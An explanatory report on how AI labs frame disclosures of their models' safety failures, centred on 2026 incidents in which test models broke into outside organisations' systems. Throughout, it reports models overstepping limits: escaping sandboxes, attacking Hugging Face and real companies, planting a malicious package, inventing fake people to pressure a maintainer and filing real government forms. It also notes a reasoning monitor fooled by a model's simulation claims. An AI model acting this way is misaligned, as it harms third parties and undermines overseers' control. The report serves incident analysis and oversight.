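# How competition shapes AI labs' accounts of their own safety failures, and what rivals can learn from them

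## What is an AI lab incident disclosure, and what is competitive framing?

An incident disclosure is a developer's account, public or confidential, of a case in which its AI system caused harm, nearly caused harm, or crossed a limit set for it. The few developers that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are usually called AI labs. They use similar methods to build and test similar systems, so a failure at one is fairly good evidence of a weakness at the others. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems, Anthropic searched its own test records and reported three cases of its models entering outside organisations' systems.

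The labs also compete for the same customers, investors and staff, and for the trust of the same governments, so the company that knows most about a failure has the most to lose from describing it. Competitive framing means describing one's own failure in a way that compares well with rivals, by choosing what to say, what to leave out or when to disclose it.

### Incidents and near misses

There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that they differ on whether harm must have happened. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, counts an event only if an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights or damage to property. The EU's AI Act defines the "serious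 incidents" that companies must report in much the same way. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also accepts events that nearly caused harm. Most categories in California's law on advanced models require death, injury or catastrophe, but one covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

A newer definition does not require any harm. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), covers AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as a web browser. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and these compromise the limits its operator set to define the task or to keep humans in charge. If an attacker induced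 the action, for example by hiding instructions in a web page, it does not count as uninstructed. A "control near-miss" stops short of a control incident but carries "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The agencies distinguish both from a cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system, whereas a control incident originates in the AI system.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which the choice of definition matters. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. This looks like a control incident by the agencies' definition,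 but it is probably not an incident by the OECD's. A lab's report of "no incidents this year" could therefore be true or false depending on which definition it used.

The wider sense is better for learning, because people can learn the same thing from a weak control whether or not luck prevented the damage. The same reasoning supports counting near misses, which are events that caused no harm but easily could have. Mature high-risk industries collect reports of near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a meeting notice, uses "incident" even more broadly, to include attacks on AI systems and harm from people misusing them.

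### The forms a disclosure takes

The form of a disclosure largely determines who can learn from it. A blog post is quick to publish and anyone can read it. One example is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026. A technical report gives more detail on methods and data and usually comes later. A system card is the safety document that a lab publishes with a new model. It covers many tests, so an incident may take up only a paragraph.

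Other disclosures never reach the public. A confidential report goes to a regulator, sometimes because the law requires it, and rivals may not see it. A private notice goes to other labs. In March 2025, six large developers signed a voluntary agreement to exchange such notices through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, from reporting, which goes one way, to an authority, after an event that meets set criteria. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists seven design dimensions on which reporting systems differ, including who submits reports, who receives them, and whether reporters stay anonymous.

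One event may also produce several disclosures. On 3 August, Anthropic corrected a detail in its July post. At the end of August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that a deeper analysis was still under way. Sidhu and colleagues propose that reporters label each document as initial, follow-up or final, so that readers don't mistake early findings for final ones.

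### What another lab needs to know

An accurate disclosure can still be of little use to engineers at other companies. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant hand over confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Public advisories describe the attack but leave out the logs, the model's intermediate reasoning, the design of the filters that should have caught the email, and the details of the fix. An engineer at another company can learn from them that such an attack is possible, but not why Copilot followed the instructions or whether their own product has the same weakness.

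Official reporting templates help only partly. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* serves mainly policymakers, who want to spot high-risk systems and compare impacts across countries. A peer who has to decide what to change on Monday morning needs answers to seven narrower questions:

1. What happened? The model's actions in order and their effects, with the exact model and version, kept apart from any explanation of them.
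2. Under what conditions? The instructions the model had, its tools and access, its settings, and which protections were on or off.
3. How often, and out of how many runs? The number of failures, next to the number of comparable runs in which the same failure could have occurred.
4. How did the lab detect it, and how late? Who or what noticed, with the dates of the event, of its discovery and of the first notice to those affected.
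5. Which safeguards failed? Those that were missing, those that were present and did not work, and any that did.
6. What did the lab change? Repairs already in place, kept apart from plans.
7. How certain is each statement? Known, estimated or unknown, item by item.

Most of these come from Ezell and colleagues' recommendations on agent logs, versions and tools, and from the template that Sidhu and colleagues drafted. The template has a field for what the system did, with an instruction to leave out causes. Keeping the two separate lets a reader accept the facts and still doubt the stated causes.

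Anthropic's July post partly answers the question about frequency. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained access to real systems, or about one in 23,500. Many disclosures offer less than this. But the total covers every run in which the model could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic gave no separate count of runs in the faulty test environments. Other labs therefore can't work out from the post how often a model attacks once it encounters a real system, and that rate could be far higher.

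The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified all three by the next day and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, so most of the delay came before discovery. Hoefer describes a similar case, in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, the company noticed in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The means of detection matters as much as the delay, because other labs can use it to judge whether their own monitoring would have caught the problem. In an analysis that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI cloud services.

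The post also lists missing safeguards, including a check of every route to the internet before testing and live monitoring of the logs. It is weaker on what Anthropic had changed. Anthropic had halted its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review, but many of the other changes, such as wider monitoring of transcripts, were still only planned. The post is better at stating how certain its findings are. The newest of the three models had stopped when it realised its target was real, but Anthropic warned that three isolated events could not establish that newer models behave better. Without that warning, another lab might have relaxed its controls for newer models.

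### Who reads a disclosure

Rival engineers are only one audience for a disclosure, and probably seldom the one its writer thinks about most. Customers want to know whether their data is safe and whether to keep buying. Investors want to know what the failure will cost. Regulators look for a broken rule or a danger to others, and courts want to establish what the company knew and when. Recruits also read disclosures to judge what sort of company they would be joining. The website The State of AI recounts a Wall Street Journal interview with an employee who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety.

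These readers put conflicting pressures on what a lab writes. Hoefer notes that a candid report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, and that these details help prevent the next incident but would help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the labs, concedes that information sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear penalties, lawsuits or competitive disadvantage.

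Anthropic's prospectus for a public share offering, published on 26 October 2026, gives some idea of the money involved. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages deal with risks to the business, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts that part at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's equivalent. Anthropic tells investors that misaligned models, meaning models that depart from what their developers intend, could end up "operating outside of our intended controls". It also warns that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay or drop purchases. An unflattering account of a safety failure could presumably reduce sales in the same way.

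The State of AI observes that Anthropic had long been able to talk of catastrophe with little risk to itself, and that such talk was even part of its brand. By contrast, it notes, the company is legally liable for the risk factors it gives buyers of stock in a prospectus. But these risk factors are warnings about what might go wrong and don't describe an event, so a rival's engineer could not use them to answer any of the seven questions.

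### Four forms of competitive framing

Readers compare labs whether or not the labs invite it. When Fortune (2026) covered Anthropic's July disclosure, it introduced OpenAI as the company's "bitter rival in the AI race". A lab that expects such coverage has four main ways of improving its place in it, each of which an imaginary example makes easier to recognise:

- Comparison with rivals sets the failure beside a worse one: "Our agent reached one outside server, whereas a competitor's reached dozens."
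- Attribution of blame assigns the failure to a cause, such as the model, the test setup, a supplier, a user or management: "A contractor's faulty settings let our agent onto the internet."
- A claim of proactive discovery credits the company with finding the failure by its own search before anyone outside reported it: "Our own audit found the problem before anyone had complained."
- Silence or delay works through timing: a lab learns in March that its agent deleted a customer's files, and announces it in September, the day after a rival admits something worse.

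All of these statements can be true, so the test is whether the framing displaces or distorts information that other labs need. Suppose the lab with one breached server ran 200 tests and its competitor ran 50,000. The comparison is accurate but distorts the answer on frequency, because the lab's agent may well misbehave more often per test. Suppose the contractor did choose the wrong settings, but the lab approved them and had no monitor that would have detected the problem. Blaming the contractor then displaces the answer on safeguards, and a lab with a different contractor wrongly concludes that it is safe. The claim about the audit does little harm if the lab also gives the dates and explains what prompted the search.

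A disclosure isn't at fault merely because it flatters the lab. The sentence "Unlike the failure a competitor reported in May, ours occurred only when the agent had administrator rights" makes the lab look better, but every other lab can also learn from it which permissions to check first. The test doesn't require guessing at motives, which outsiders can rarely establish.

Omissions are hard to assess because nobody can check an account that does not exist, and they tend to come to light only when an outsider, a regulator or a court uncovers the facts. Labs can also have honest reasons for leaving things out. Logs contain personal data, details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, and the Frontier Model Forum argues that deadlines set too early produce unreliable reports (though its members are the companies that would have to meet them). An omission is easier to assess if the lab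 states what it is withholding and why, and lets an outsider examine the material. In July Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts, saying it did so to protect the affected organisations. It also said it was discussing a review in which METR, an independent evaluation group, would have access to all the transcripts. Other labs therefore knew that transcripts were missing and who might eventually read them, but not whether the missing transcripts mattered.

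## What happened when four labs' models broke into outside systems in 2026?

Between July and September 2026, the public learned that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Labs run these tests before releasing a model to find out how much it could help an attacker. In the usual format, called capture-the-flag, the model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. To measure the most a model can do, labs switch off some of the protections that customers' versions have.

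These events involved two kinds of failure. At OpenAI, models got past the isolation on the company's own infrastructure and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. All four labs also had incidents in tests run with Irregular, a security company that builds test environments. Internet access was open by mistake in those tests, so the models did not have to break out of isolation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported another incident in the same weeks, but its testers had given the models internet access on purpose.

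### July: OpenAI and Anthropic

Hugging Face was the first to disclose an attack, before anyone knew whose model was responsible. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an AI agent had broken into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure and that the company's own monitoring had caught the intrusion. The agent had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. Its staff wanted to use an AI model to go through more than 17,000 logged events and reconstruct the attack. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the material because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The team then switched to an open-weight model, which it could run on its own machines.

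Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the attacker was a combination of two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, and they had broken into Hugging Face to look for the solutions. On 20 July, OpenAI had described a separate incident, in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

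In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page post-mortem, to which OpenAI contributed, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own post, Fortune reported. OpenAI disclosed in the bullet points that its models had also used exposed credentials during the attack to enter four accounts on four other services.

On 30 July, Anthropic published the three incidents from its review of 141,006 test runs. All three had happened in or through Irregular's test environment. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and neither company knew that the access was in fact open. The incidents were quite different from one another:

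- Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real web domain. In four runs it attacked the real company instead and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on PyPI, the public registry for the programming language Python. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
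- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application.

The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and over the next few days Irregular told other labs that they had similar cases.

### August: AISI, Meta and Irregular

On 4 August, the UK institute AISI published its *Incident Report* (2026). Its staff had run one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations, 19 times in all. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented fake people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm. Its security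 team had noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour.

AISI also gave the number of runs for each model, so a rate can be calculated. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5 out of 43, or about one in five. The test itself probably raised the rate, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. In other runs, the agent broke the rules even though it had the instructions it needed. Results from one hard challenge can't establish how Mythos 5 behaves elsewhere, but they show that the rate can be far above Anthropic's one run in 23,500 once a model has internet access.

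On the same day, OpenAI (2026) confirmed its part in the AISI case, which it had heard about only the day before, and disclosed another incident. Irregular had told the company on 29 July that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website during a test because the site's domain matched the fictional target's name. The model had then found and used credentials to operate the site. OpenAI said this incident was separate from the attack on Hugging Face and that Irregular had mentioned related incidents at other labs.

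On 5 August, a Meta spokesperson confirmed that one of its models had also hacked another company, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Meta was still investigating. It said in a statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026).

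Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, on 14 August. It concentrated on one scenario, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's production database. Irregular's engineers had invented the company's name without noticing that it matched a real but little-known domain. The instructions included the simulated target's addresses, and in most runs the models kept to those addresses, but in "a handful of cases" they targeted the real domain. Irregular said this happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run, which made the problem hard to spot.

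The Record pointed out in *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that Irregular's post didn't give the total number of incidents or reveal anything the labs had not already disclosed. Irregular had earlier declined to say whether there were cases beyond those at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Semafor reported that the company has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests.

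OpenAI published its full account of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, in a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Its models had compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, running code on 41 servers and downloading four private code repositories. They had also entered an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. On 19 July, an alert about suspicious activity on OpenAI's systems led the company to investigate, and a day later staff connected the activity to the attack Hugging Face had announced.

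In the technical report, OpenAI also disclosed much earlier signs of trouble:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that someone or something had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI shut the service down, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July.
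- On 8 July, agents were on the internet again.

OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of these signals. Some staff had seen the behaviour since late May, but nobody at the company linked it to Hugging Face until 20 July. The date on which OpenAI "knew" therefore depends on whether that means knowing about the behaviour or about its link to Hugging Face.

### September: a fourth case at Anthropic, and Google

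Anthropic had meanwhile found a fourth incident. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR came across a set of test runs with internet access that the July search had missed. In one of them, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside system in January 2026. Anthropic (2026) disclosed the break-in in an alignment assessment, a study of why the models had behaved as they did, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September. The earlier counts, of three incidents and of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, were therefore both too low. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the company found no further case as severe as the four.

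The assessment also made one of the July incidents look worse. Anthropic had reported in July that Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and gained access to a database. It now added that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

On 18 September, Google became the last of the four labs to confirm such an incident, in which its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May during a test run by Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that The Wall Street Journal published the story first. As in the OpenAI case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. The model stopped once it identified the companies as real, and Google said its staff had contacted those affected.

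The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had known about the break-ins since the end of July and had felt that they did not require public disclosure. Irregular wrote in its August post that it had timed the post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had not yet commented. Later in the post, Irregular wrote more accurately of giving "some of the relevant parties" time to complete their disclosures.

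After Google's confirmation, Irregular said that the breaches at all four companies were part of the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). The table lists the cases in the order they became public.

| Lab | Date of event | Who detected it | Date the lab knew | Date made public | Who made it public first |
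|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI separately, on its own systems | 20 July; early signs from late May | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI for its own role |
| Anthropic (Irregular's tests, three incidents) | April onwards | Anthropic | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI (Irregular's tests) | Not stated by OpenAI | Irregular | 29 July | 4 August | OpenAI |
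| Anthropic and OpenAI (AISI's tests) | 25–28 July | AISI | OpenAI: 3 August; Anthropic: not stated | 4 August | AISI, with OpenAI on the same day |
| Meta (Irregular's tests) | May, according to Constantin | Irregular | Late July, according to Irregular | 5 August | Meta |
| Anthropic (Irregular's tests, fourth incident) | January | Anthropic | August | 9 September | Anthropic |
| Google (Irregular's tests) | May | Irregular | End of July | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal |

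Some event dates in press coverage are unreliable. Constantin places all the incidents in Irregular's tests in May. That matches what Google confirmed, but Anthropic's pages date the earliest of its first three incidents to April and the fourth to January. Neither OpenAI's post on the Irregular case nor Irregular's post gives an event date.

### One issue or several?

Irregular's statement that this was one issue is partly right. Irregular supplied the test environment in each case, and it was open to the internet when it should not have been. Several labs also ran the same scenario. Irregular wrote that it had accidentally used the name of one real domain in its test, and that different customers' models had attacked that domain, so adding up the victims the labs reported may count the same company more than once. Without a total from Irregular, outsiders can't work out how many organisations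 the models broke into.

But Irregular went further in August, writing that the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario" and that the disclosures were "not materially separate incidents". This doesn't fit what Anthropic had published two weeks earlier. Each of Anthropic's first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and the name clash explains only the one with Opus 4.7. The security company that ran Mythos 5's package had nothing to do with any fictional target, and the model had no information that the company existed. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". That seems correct, since open internet access was a common cause of separate break-ins with different victims.

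If one fault caused the incidents, it lasted about six months, from Anthropic's fourth incident in January until Anthropic and Irregular discovered the open access in late July. During that time, neither Irregular nor any of the four labs appears to have noticed that supposedly sealed tests could reach the internet.

Other labs should count the Irregular cases as roughly one containment failure, regardless of how many labs announced it, because the cases share a cause. Constantin argues that one misconfigured test environment is evidence about how labs manage suppliers, whereas four labs independently losing control of their models would be evidence about what models can do. The Hugging Face attack was a separate failure, and it is more worrying for engineers who believe their own isolation works.

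The models had the same access to outside systems but behaved differently. Gemini and Anthropic's research model stopped when they recognised that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 also recognised this in all four of its runs, but carried on. A lab that attributes the whole affair to supplier error would miss this difference.

After Google's disclosure, OpenAI reported six incidents in September, and in October Anthropic published the false tip to the Philadelphia police and the forms that its model had filed on a government website. By 10 October, the Associated Press had compiled a running chronology, which ABC News published as *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). It lists OpenAI's discovery that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, including that of the financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI said it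 had found no evidence of a compromise.

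## How do labs compare themselves with rivals and claim early discovery?

Anthropic's post of 30 July, which disclosed its first three incidents, closes with a comparison. Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing its account of the Hugging Face attack, then wrote that its own incidents were "otherwise quite different" in four ways:

1. Anthropic had found them through a "proactive review" of its test records, and the affected organisations had not noticed anything.
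2. OpenAI's models had exploited a novel vulnerability to get out of isolation, whereas Claude had used a path to the internet that was already open.
3. The incidents were closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks.)
4. Anthropic's most recent model had stopped when it realised that its target was real.

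All four differences favour Anthropic. The list leaves out the delay in discovery, which favours OpenAI. On the facts public at the time, OpenAI took about a week to discover that its models had attacked Hugging Face, while Anthropic took about three months to discover its earliest break-in. The list also mentions the model that stopped, but not Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was real and kept attacking. Anthropic wasn't hiding its delay or Opus 4.7's behaviour, since it had described both earlier in the post, but anyone who skipped to the end would get too favourable an impression of Anthropic.

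The distinction between an open path and a novel vulnerability is the most useful of the four to other labs, because the two call for different safeguards. An open path is a configuration error, which a lab can find by testing whether a supposedly sealed environment can reach the internet. That test would miss a flaw nobody knows about, so the lab also needs further layers of isolation and live monitoring. Anthropic drew much the same lesson, writing on 31 August that it had learned from its own incidents that it was relying on a single layer of defence, and from OpenAI's that it should also harden the sandbox, the isolated test environment itself.

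But the facts don't show that Claude is better behaved than OpenAI's models, as this contrast also suggests. Anthropic's models already had internet access, and the company acknowledged in the August post that they "had no need to 'hack out' of anything". In September, Anthropic reported new tests, including tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking its sandbox. Mythos 5 was the most willing of the models tested to leave its sandbox or act against outsiders. So the July incidents may have differed from OpenAI's only in what the models had the opportunity to do.

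The point about the proactive review includes a practical warning that victims may never notice an attack, so a lab can't wait for complaints. But the word "proactive" mainly serves to rank the two companies. Near the top of the same post, Anthropic called the review "retrospective" and wrote that it had begun the work in response to OpenAI's incident.

Anthropic's claim of an operational failure is riskier for other labs to rely on. It implied that OpenAI's case was the more serious kind of failure, and it gave a cause before Anthropic had finished investigating. Anthropic withdrew the claim in September. A lab that believed it might fix its network settings but not its training.

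Anthropic was comparing its own models with one another when it described the one that stopped, so that result doesn't really distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI. It would do so only if all of OpenAI's agents had carried on, which Anthropic could not have known. In August, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had "walked away" after seeing others attack Hugging Face. Both companies therefore had some runs in which a model held back and others in which it did not. Anthropic's comparison of its models is probably of most interest to a customer deciding whether to buy the latest Claude.

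Ranking the two labs' models properly would require knowing how often each attacks when given the same opportunity. Anthropic at least gave a number of runs, whereas OpenAI's July post gave none. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a note by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, still calls the two disclosures a "helpful comparison", but cautions that two in nine days don't establish an industry pattern. Companies that use AI agents could have made that comparison without Anthropic's list, because the facts were already in the two posts.

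### Making a failure into everyone's problem

A lab can also present its failure as one case of an industry-wide problem. This can be just as flattering as claiming to be better than its rivals, because a shared problem reflects badly on no lab in particular.

OpenAI's posts claim early discovery while also advertising how capable its models are. OpenAI opened its July post by saying it expected attacks like the one on Hugging Face "to become more commonplace" as more models acquired hacking skills. In the next paragraph it called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". Together, the two statements imply that other companies will have this problem once they catch up with OpenAI. The post also included a chart from AISI comparing models' performance on long hacking exercises, and OpenAI commented that the incident implied such capabilities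 "do apply in real-world settings".

OpenAI then encouraged security teams to apply for "trusted access", a programme that lets them use its models for defence. It had already enrolled Hugging Face. The offer met a need, because the safeguards on commercial models had blocked Hugging Face's staff when they tried to analyse the attack. But it is also a way for OpenAI to win users, and it doesn't help another lab contain a model.

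In August, OpenAI wrote that many other companies' models "will soon reach comparable capabilities" and called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. If the forecast is right, other labs have good reason to prepare. But the forecast draws attention away from what was specific to OpenAI, such as the decision on 27 June to let a test continue after an alert.

Some figures in the same post are much more useful than the word "unprecedented". Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 before the incident. During the attack, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised came from those 198. Other labs can immediately check their own tests for tasks that may have no solution.

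In a much shorter statement, Meta said its model had exploited a vulnerability "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies", according to Reuters. This was accurate, since Anthropic and OpenAI had by then both disclosed break-ins during Irregular's tests. But OpenAI had also disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which had a different cause, and Meta didn't specify which incidents it meant. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and that it did not involve an escape from a sandbox. Other labs could then tell which of the two problems to check for.

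A Meta spokesperson told Osmonbekov (2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*) that the company would publish a "full retrospective" once it had all the facts. In the meantime, Meta still faced scrutiny despite comparing itself with others. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to the company that its incident "and others by competing companies' models" demonstrated the risks of using unreleased models internally. Presenting a failure as a common problem may reduce the blame on one company, but it also gives legislators a reason to regulate all of them.

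Labs were claiming to be first well before these incidents. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how attackers misused the company's models. The title is carefully worded, since "first reported" allows for earlier campaigns that went unreported. But in the executive summary, Anthropic called its safeguards "generally effective" before it mentioned the campaign, which it introduced as one "we identified and disrupted". Readers therefore learned of the company's success in catching the attackers before they learned what the attackers had managed to do. In its July post, OpenAI also claimed both that the event was unprecedented and that the company had discovered it.

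### What research on brand scandals suggests

Roehm and Tybout's marketing study *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?* (2006) used three experiments to identify when a scandal at one brand worsens people's beliefs about competing brands and the whole product category. Arway's master's thesis *Rival Brands' Response Strategies to Mitigate the Negative Spillover Effects* (2019), which set out to replicate that work, explains that a scandal spills over to a rival only if people think of the rival when they hear about the scandal and regard the scandal as evidence about the rival. For example, contaminated beef at one burger chain may put people off another that they assume buys and cooks its meat in the same way.

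The effect also appears outside the laboratory. *Brands May Suffer Impact from Rivals' Bad Press* (Ames, 2017) summarises research on car recalls, which found that under some conditions a significant share of the negative talk about one brand spread to others.

AI labs meet both conditions. Journalists routinely name them together, and the labs build and test their models in similar ways. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to distance itself from OpenAI after OpenAI's disclosure. *Mitigating negative spillover effects in a product-harm crisis*, a marketing paper, starts from the premise that competitors should proactively dissociate themselves from a brand in trouble. Its two experiments compared stressing one's differences from that brand ("differentiation"), stressing one's own strengths ("bolstering"), and making no response. Anthropic's list has elements of both differentiation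 and bolstering.

Denying any connection with a scandal is less promising. Dentoni, Tonsor and Calantone summarised three decades of research, including Roehm and Tybout's, and concluded that such denials may be ineffective. If Arway's explanation is right, a denial could even backfire by making people think of two brands together when they otherwise might not. Anthropic was also in a weaker position than an innocent competitor, because it was stressing its differences from OpenAI while disclosing three break-ins of its own.

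These studies measure what people believe about a brand but don't test whether those beliefs are accurate. Spillover from one burger chain to another may be unfair, but among AI labs it is often a reasonable inference. Anthropic, for example, read about OpenAI's failure, searched its own records and found break-ins. A lab that prevents spillover by contrasting itself with a rival can therefore protect its reputation while discouraging other labs from searching their own records.

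### Who found the failures first?

Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, and no victim had complained. But it wrote in both July and August that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted the search. *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, a commentary from the technology analyst firm Constellation Research, asserts that Anthropic would not otherwise have known. Nobody can prove this, but it fits the record. Anthropic explained in August that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts after the fact. A company-wide security drive in the spring had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners. Calling the review "proactive" is fair in the sense that it came before any complaint, but Anthropic had held the evidence for months and looked at it only after a rival's failure.

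PyPI's automated security systems caught part of the damage before Anthropic did and removed Mythos 5's malicious package. Anthropic informed PyPI's staff of the incident after its own review.

The July search was also incomplete, because Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. OpenAI's disclosure had led Anthropic to the first three incidents, and preparations for METR's review led it to the fourth.

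The later search of roughly 481 million transcripts is much stronger evidence that no case as severe remains undiscovered. It found all four known incidents again, so it can evidently detect such cases. Some caution is still warranted because Claude carried out the second stage of the review. In separate tests, Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that everything was a simulation. Labs running similar searches should therefore check the model's actions as well as its explanations of them.

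OpenAI's claim is harder to defend. In a July post, it described how its models had broken into Hugging Face's servers, then wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". OpenAI began the post with Hugging Face's disclosure, and in the sentence after the claim it credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems. But a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had independently caught its models attacking Hugging Face.

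According to the technical report, however, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. The alert on 19 July came six days after the attack ended and concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI treats that activity as separate from the events that led to the break-in. While investigating the alert, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July.

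Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI's team had therefore discovered some misbehaviour internally, but needed Hugging Face's evidence to confirm the connection with the attack.

OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", including the behaviour that staff saw in late May and the alert of 27 June. OpenAI's blog post of 26 August admits a mistake, stating that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but its technical report of the same day says only that they "could have".

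OpenAI explained that the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the agents' message board, although the responders who investigated the alert on 27 June had already identified it. Information could fail to reach leaders in this way at any large lab, so other labs would benefit from knowing why the responders thought it safe to let the test continue and whom they told, but OpenAI's report doesn't explain either. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticises the report for containing essentially none of OpenAI employees' reasoning and no verbatim reasoning from the models.

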